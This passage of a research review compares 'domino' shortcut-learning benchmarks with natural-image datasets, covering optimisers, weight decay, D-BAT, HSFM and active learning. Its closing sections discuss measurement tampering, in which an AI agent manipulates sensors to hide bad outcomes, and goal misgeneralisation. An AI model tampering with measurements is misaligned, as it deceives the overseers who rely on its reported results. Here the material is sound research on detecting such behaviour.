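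Hidayat mainly tested whether ensembles help. Averaging eight LeNets raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% with eight photographs per digit, but only from 37.5% to 42.1% with four. Shah and colleagues had found no benefit from ensembles whose networks all relied on the same simple feature. Averaging seems to help when the shortcut is hard enough that separately trained networks follow it on different images.

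### Adam against stochastic gradient descent

*The Rich and the Simple* compares two common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, on images that join a digit to a car or truck. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error changes when that weight changes slightly. Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients for the same weight. The table gives ordinary and decoded worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

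| Network and correlation | SGD | Adam | SGD, decoded | Adam, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

Networks trained with Adam had higher decoded accuracy in every row, by 11 to 23 points, so they contained more usable information about vehicles, but they still relied on the digit. Even in the best case, the ResNet-18 trained with Adam misclassified about 86% of its worst group, and at 99% correlation worst-group accuracy was close to zero with both optimisers. The deeper network also had lower decoded accuracy in every comparison, which fits the effect of depth that Hermann and colleagues found on synthetic data.

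The explanation builds on the slab data from 2020. One class forms a single cluster, and the other forms two clusters, one above and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also depends on height. As in the proof by Shah and colleagues, the gradients on a hidden unit's weight for height mostly cancel, while those on its weight for horizontal position all point the same way.

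Suppose the gradient is 1 for the horizontal weight and 0.01 for the height weight. Gradient descent changes the first weight 100 times as much as the second. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. That sign depends on the unit's starting weight, so some units specialise in the upper cluster and others in the lower one. The network needs both kinds of unit to use a slab.

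*The Rich and the Simple* proves this contrast for a simplified Adam without running averages, assuming unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while the simplified Adam learns a bent one. A second theorem covers Adam with long running averages when each cluster shrinks to a point, and shows a smaller difference in the same direction. In experiments with Gaussian clusters, Adam improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Its boundary was less bent when it trained on small batches, which the domino experiments also used.

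Some of SGD's deficit in the domino comparison may come from slow training. Both optimisers ran for up to 500 passes with a batch size of 32 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. The starting learning rate was 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and the paper reports no search over other values for this dataset. Du trained a ResNet-18 on similar pictures with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, which is 100 times SGD's starting rate here.

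The digits with coloured patches are better evidence on whether the learning rate explains Adam's advantage. In that experiment, SGD used a learning rate of 0.1, and both optimisers trained to the same loss. When the patch colours were swapped, SGD scored 66.6% and Adam 86%. The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain Adam's advantage, but how large the advantage is on dominoes remains uncertain.

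### Weight decay and longer training

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this eventually makes a network give up a shortcut. They assume that a network relying on the shortcut needs larger weights than one relying on the real content. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the sums of squared weights in the two cases, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of the decay, the delay for SGD should be proportional to

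log(*V*₁/*V*₂) / (*η* × *λ*).

Doubling the weight decay should halve the time it takes the network to stop relying on the shortcut. The network would keep the shortcut throughout training if the decay were very weak, and very strong decay would prevent it from learning anything well.

Their main test uses CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured border four pixels wide instead of a second image. Each of the ten classes has its own border colour, which matches the class in 95% of the training images. The test photographs have no border. A small convolutional network gave these results after 200 passes through the training data.

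| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 26–44% |

The theory predicts the highest accuracy at intermediate decay, and a figure caption in the paper describes such a peak. But in the main text's results, weak decay does as well or better. The predicted relation between decay and delay did not appear either. A ResNet-18 fits the theory more closely, with accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, though each figure comes from a single run.

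The paper's assumption about weight size is also inconsistent. In its formal definition, the shortcut solution has the larger weights, but in its argument for why networks find the shortcut first, that solution has the smaller weights.

When the border colour always matched the class, the network relied on it throughout training, and its accuracy without borders was 10.2%, about chance. Truong and Truong treat this as a control that confirms the theory. But the theory concerns data that the shortcut and the real content can each fit perfectly. Of the correlations they tested, only complete correlation lets a network fit the data perfectly from the border alone. The delayed switch should therefore be possible there, but the network showed no sign of it in 200 passes through the training data.

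A border is also a much simpler clue than a digit, because each class always has the same flat colour. These experiments therefore indicate little about how long a network would keep relying on a handwritten 0 or 1. The closest evidence for dominoes comes from Tsoy and Konstantinov's single network, in which longer training at complete correlation made the photographs harder to decode.

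## Whether domino results carry over to natural data

Most papers that test a method on dominoes also test it on photographs or medical images. The gains on dominoes often differ greatly from the gains on these other images, and they aren't always larger.

### D-BAT on artificial and natural images

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets and three more realistic ones, Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17. Waterbirds has images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, with product pictures and clip art for training and ordinary photographs for testing. Camelyon17 has images of lymph node tissue, some with cancer, and its test images come from a hospital that isn't in the training set. The table gives average accuracy when D-BAT used unlabelled images similar to the test images. The last column gives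 the share of the standard network's errors that D-BAT removed.

| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 77.9 | 89% |
| Digit with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 41.9 | 89% |
| Digit with vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 12.8 | 65% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 2.7 | 19% |
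| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 0.7 | 1% |

The gain on clothing dominoes is about 15 times the gain on Waterbirds, but D-BAT had much less to correct on Waterbirds. The two halves of the dominoes always agreed in training, whereas the background matches the bird in only 95% of Waterbirds training images, which provides some evidence that the label depends on the bird. The standard network scores 86.0% on Waterbirds test images, half of which have a background that conflicts with the bird, so it must classify at least 72% of the conflicting images correctly. On clothing dominoes, the standard network classified only about 6% of the conflicting images correctly.

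The CelebA experiment by Benoit and colleagues does not have this difference, because its shortcut was complete. D-BAT's accuracy was 10 points higher with the most favourable unlabelled photographs than with photographs without conflicts, a much smaller gain than on either kind of domino.

Office-Home has no planted shortcut, and an object in a photograph has many clues to its class, such as outline, colour, texture and surroundings. The number of classes also matters. With two classes, a network that must disagree with another has only one answer left. Office-Home has 65, and D-BAT groups together the 64 that the first network didn't predict, so any of them counts as disagreement. The penalty therefore does little to determine which rule the second network learns. The gain of 0.7 points is no larger than the variation between runs.

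D-BAT removed a larger share of the errors on Camelyon17 than on vehicle dominoes. It also lost less of its gain when the unlabelled images didn't match the test images. With unlabelled tissue images from a different hospital, it reached 88.8% accuracy on Camelyon17 and kept two thirds of the gain. It kept only one third on vehicle dominoes when the unlabelled images showed unused classes.

It is harder to tell why D-BAT helped on Camelyon17. The best value of *α*, the weight of the agreement loss, was one millionth, the smallest Pagliardini and colleagues tried. At that setting, an unlabelled image on which both networks give the same answer with 99% confidence adds only about 0.000004 to the loss. The second network may have learned a different feature, as on dominoes, or the penalty may have helped in some other way. With domino images, the researchers could have tested which explanation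 was right by randomising each half.

Pagliardini and colleagues also used different networks, with small LeNets for the dominoes and much larger ResNets for the natural images. They don't say whether the ResNets were pretrained. A pretrained network may already have features for birds or everyday objects, which changes what a second network has to learn.

Another of their experiments measured how confident networks are on unfamiliar classes, which domino accuracy doesn't show. They trained groups of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100 pictures. Ordinary groups often gave their answers a probability above 90%. With D-BAT, which used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as unlabelled images, most probabilities were below 70%, and accuracy on the familiar classes was only slightly lower (91.2% against 92%). This addresses the problem from the 2020 experiment, where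 a network using one clue stayed confident when the other clue changed.

### Waterbirds with the backgrounds removed

Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to a like-for-like comparison, because they varied the correlation in Waterbirds as they did in their dominoes. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four versions of the training set, then tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

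| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background random | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

At complete correlation, the network misclassified more than 60% of its worst group when backgrounds were present. Without them, it did almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey. It had therefore learned to classify birds, and its own last layer used the bird features when no background indicated the other class. Domino networks trained at complete correlation, by contrast, scored 0% in the worst group, and in *Beyond Distribution Shift* their accuracy was about 50% after the researchers blanked out an easier shortcut.

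Pretraining probably explains much of the contrast. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so the ResNet-50 started with features that distinguished them and only had to learn which features matched the labels. The domino networks of Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights. But the shortcuts also differ. Lakes and forests vary much more than zeros and ones, so a network may take longer to learn them. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

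Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of shortcut reliance. The network in the bottom row of the table never saw a natural background in training, so it couldn't have learned to use one as a shortcut. Yet natural backgrounds reduced its accuracy by 20 points, to about the level of the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar clutter behind a bird can cause errors by itself. This interference should matter less in domino images, because the digit never covers or surrounds the vehicle.

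### How HSFM ranks methods on dominoes

Domino images are now one of several standard tests for methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts. *HSFM* uses them alongside Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in which the animals' surroundings change between training and testing. Like last-layer retraining, its method changes only the last layer of a trained network, but it chooses the training data for that layer differently.

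1. Take the network's features for a few training images. On dominoes, this means 16 images per class.
2. Find the validation images with the highest loss, 256 per class on dominoes.
3. Adjust the stored features so that a last layer trained on them does better on these hard images.
4. Train the last layer on the adjusted features, then return to the second step.

On dominoes, all 40 rounds take about 16 seconds on one graphics processor. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Decompose-and-Compose makes new training images by combining parts of existing ones, and DDB makes them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

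| Method | Dominoes | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.6% | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.0% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 89.2% | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB | not tested | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| HSFM | 90.4% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% |

HSFM gains 11.8 points on dominoes, less than on any of the other three datasets, while D-BAT showed the opposite pattern. HSFM's gain is smaller on dominoes because the standard network already scores 78.6%. The *HSFM* split has a 90% correlation, with 796 conflicting images in training, so the pretrained network learns to use the vehicle fairly well without any special method.

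The domino ranking is also weak evidence that HSFM is better than last-layer retraining. Each test group has 490 images, so HSFM's lead of 0.4 points is a difference of two images. Sampling error alone is about 1.4 points for a group of this size, and repeating the training on the same test set doesn't reduce it. The order of the three methods with domino scores is compatible with their order on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on MetaShift, Decompose-and-Compose comes first and last-layer retraining comes last, 5.5 points behind. *HSFM* attributes the weak result of last-layer retraining there to the validation set of only 81 images.

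*HSFM* also describes its method as using group labels only to choose between models. This understates how much the validation set helps on dominoes, because it has about 500 images of each combination of digit and vehicle. If the standard network does as well on these images as on the test set, it misclassifies about 220 of them, and all of those can fit among the 512 hard images. The method therefore needs many labelled images that conflict, though it doesn't need to know which ones they are.

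DDB has no domino score. The appendix to *HSFM*, which has the same first author as the DDB paper, shows some generated examples and explains that diffusion models work poorly on small, synthetic images. They can't reliably produce a domino with the other digit. This is a limitation of DDB, but it is weak evidence of how DDB would do on photographs, where its scores are among the best in the table. A ranking based only on dominoes would have ranked DDB too low.

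The paper also tests a large pretrained model, CLIP, on Waterbirds and a modified CelebA, but not on dominoes. A last layer trained in the standard way on CLIP's features scored 68.4% in the worst Waterbirds group, and HSFM raised this to 80.5%. The standard score is lower than the ResNet-50's 74.6%, although only the ResNet-50 had all its layers trained on Waterbirds. Large-scale pretraining evidently doesn't stop a last layer from relying on the background. The same may not hold for a digit next to a vehicle, since CLIP's features may represent both very clearly.

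### Dominoes as a test of active learning

In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) use a ten-class domino benchmark in which the digit matches the photograph in about 96% of training images. They study active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which images people should label next. The algorithm starts with 4,500 labelled images and selects 100 more at a time until 5,000 are labelled.

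CoreSet and BADGE picked conflicting images far more often than random selection did, without any information about which images conflict. CoreSet picks images that together cover the unlabelled collection, and BADGE picks a varied set of images that would change the network's weights a lot. On average, conflicting images made up 3.6% of a random batch, 30.0% of a BADGE batch and 54.4% of a CoreSet batch.

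Finding these images is only part of the problem, because the first 100 make up about 2% of the labelled data and a large network can memorise them. Chew and Wang therefore treat each new batch as a test. If *D* is the older labelled data, *Q* the new batch, *θ* the network's weights and *η* a step size, the loss after one batch is

*L*_D(*θ*) + *L*_Q(*θ* − *η*∇*L*_D(*θ*)).

The second term is the error on the new batch after a trial step that uses only the older data. Training therefore favours weights for which learning from the older images also improves the network's answers on the new ones. Each later batch adds a term of the same kind, with a trial step based on the whole loss so far.

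With CoreSet choosing the images, the new loss raised accuracy on conflicting dominoes from 41.0% to 68.8%, and with BADGE from 40.5% to 54.9%. Both combinations also worked well on Waterbirds, but there BADGE did better, reaching 69.0% against CoreSet's 64.3%. The domino results therefore correctly predicted that the new loss would help, but not which selection method would work better with it.

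### Why domino scores from different papers don't compare

The scores for standard training show how much the published versions differ. All four rows below concern MNIST digits joined to CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Source | Classes | Correlation | Network | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagliardini and colleagues | 2 | 100% | LeNet | Average, random digits | 50.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 2 | 100% | ResNet-20 | Worst group | 0% |
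| *HSFM* | 2 | 90% | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Worst group | 78.6% |
| Chew and Wang | 10 | About 96% | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Conflicting images | 25.4% |

The first two scores describe the same behaviour with different measures. The gap between 0% and 78.6% is real, but it comes from easier conditions, not a better method. *The Rich and the Simple* reports 0.8% for a ResNet-18 trained with stochastic gradient descent at 95% correlation, so partial correlation alone doesn't explain the gap. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, the push towards the vehicle is about twice as strong at 90% correlation as at 95%. Pretraining also helps, because it gives the network vehicle features before it sees any dominoes.

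Chew and Wang's 25.4%, their result when the algorithm chooses images at random, is on a different scale again. It averages accuracy over all conflicting images, so it can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, compared with 50% for two. The starting set of 4,500 images contains only about 190 conflicting ones, roughly two for each of the 90 possible mismatches. A method that scores 69% under these conditions may be better than one that scores 90% on the *HSFM* split.

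Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% for D-BAT, while Daniels and colleagues report 60.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points between runs. Their figures for standard training are close, at 86.0% and 84.7%. Pagliardini and colleagues tuned D-BAT with labelled images whose backgrounds were evenly mixed, as in the test set, while Daniels and colleagues tuned it without any. The lower score may also reflect other differences in training, but it shows how unreliable D-BAT can be when tuned without such images.

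### Benchmarks that give different rankings

Shortcut benchmarks based on photographs also rank methods differently from one another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. For example, last-layer retraining was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. So if a domino result doesn't carry over to one natural dataset, that doesn't prove the artificial images are the problem.

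Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark:

- standard training should produce clearly different accuracies for different groups;
- different methods should get different worst-group scores;
- the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as others in which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the last condition, they measure the difficulty that a shortcut causes by training two networks. One uses standard training. The other gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which discourages use of the shortcut. The measure is

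*K* = log(*P*_reweighted / *P*_standard),

where each *P* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group. A large *K* means that reweighting helps a lot, so the shortcut was a major source of error. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++.

They didn't test dominoes. Their most similar benchmark, coloured digits, had the largest accuracy differences between groups and met the other two conditions reasonably well. Completely correlated dominoes would meet the first condition even better, with group accuracies of 100% and 0%. Whether dominoes separate methods depends on the version. The three repair methods in *HSFM* score within 1.2 points of one another, while Chew and Wang's scores range from 25% to 69%.

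*K* would fail to detect shortcut reliance in dominoes whose two parts are completely correlated. Reweighting then has no conflicting images to emphasise, so the two networks are trained in the same way and *K* is about zero, as it would be for a dataset without a shortcut problem.

Other results in the same study favour controlled images. The two benchmarks that best met the third condition, Waterbirds and Citybirds, are both artificial composites. Citybirds pastes the same kinds of birds as Waterbirds onto urban and rural scenes, and this close similarity probably improved both benchmarks' scores. To check that *K* works, Bell and colleagues altered the correlation in Waterbirds and added noise to the birds or the backgrounds, and *K* changed in the expected direction. They could make these changes because they controlled the bird and the background separately, as the designer of a domino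 controls each half.

They also tested whether *K* can help someone choose a method for a new dataset, by taking the best method from the benchmark with the closest *K*. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the closest benchmark was Citybirds. Its best method, reweighting, scored 73.95% on the X-rays. The method with the best average over all benchmarks scored 71.82%, and the best of all 22 methods scored 75.08%. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result of the three strategies they compared on five of the eight datasets, often by a small margin.

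### Measurement tampering in language models

Daniels and colleagues extended ACE from images to text and code. In measurement tampering detection, an AI agent acts and several sensors report whether the outcome was good. The sensors are always correct on trusted examples, but on untrusted examples the agent may have manipulated them to hide a bad outcome. A detector has to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

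The structure resembles a domino set at complete correlation, with "all the sensors report success" in place of the digit and "the outcome was actually good" in place of the vehicle. The two always agree in the trusted examples, so a classifier trained on those examples could learn either. About 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted data are fake, which corresponds to the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues ignored the sensor readings in the untrusted data and treated its examples as unlabelled.

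This task is easier than dominoes because the agent in these datasets never tampers when the outcome is good. The two concepts can therefore conflict in only one way, when the sensors indicate success but the outcome is bad, and ACE needs to look only for that conflict. The user also knows in advance to keep the classifier that outputs "bad" when the two disagree. On dominoes, choosing the classifier takes at least one label or a person who knows the task.

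Daniels and colleagues tested two datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one with generated stories, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A method that looks for evidence of tampering did best, with 98.5% on the diamond dataset and 96.1% on the stories. ACE came within one point of it on the diamond dataset but was further behind on the stories. DivDis did worse than ACE on both, especially on the stories.

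The leading method benefits from several sensors, since an agent that fools only some of them leaves a trace. ACE and DivDis don't use this information. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no trace, but these experiments don't include such an agent. The experiments do show that a loss designed for two competing clues can work on inputs very unlike dominoes, at least when someone has already identified both clues and knows how they can conflict.

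### Shortcuts and goal misgeneralisation

In their introduction, Daniels and colleagues connect complete correlation to a broader problem in AI safety, goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the Shah and colleagues of the 2020 domino experiment) defines it as a failure in which a system gets correct feedback in training but then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent keeps following, even though it can see the penalties it is collecting.

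A domino classifier trained at complete correlation is much like this agent. Its training labels are correct, and two rules fit them equally well. It still recognizes digits almost perfectly on new images. When the halves always conflict, it scores 0%, which is worse than guessing, just as the agent does worse than moving at random when it follows the wrong bot.

The definition also requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and only some domino networks meet this condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a system as capable if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Last-layer retraining is one test of this. At complete correlation, networks trained on images whose hard half is a 7 or 9 pass easily, but those trained on images whose hard half is a vehicle do not, so the vehicle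 case is closer to a missing ability than to a wrong goal. At 95% correlation, networks do learn vehicle features, and the vehicle case is much closer to goal misgeneralisation.

The comparison is limited because domino experiments don't test planning. A classifier gives one answer per image, while the sphere-following agent has to navigate around obstacles over many steps. *Goal Misgeneralization* is mainly concerned with highly capable systems that plan and act, which could do more damage by competently pursuing the wrong goal than by breaking down.

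One remedy the paper discusses, which is close to what D-BAT and ACE attempt, is to keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a person to decide whenever they disagree. The paper warns that this may be too cautious if every model has to agree. On dominoes, with one perfect digit reader and one perfect vehicle reader, the share of images sent to a person equals the mix rate, so someone would have to check half of the images if the digits were random.
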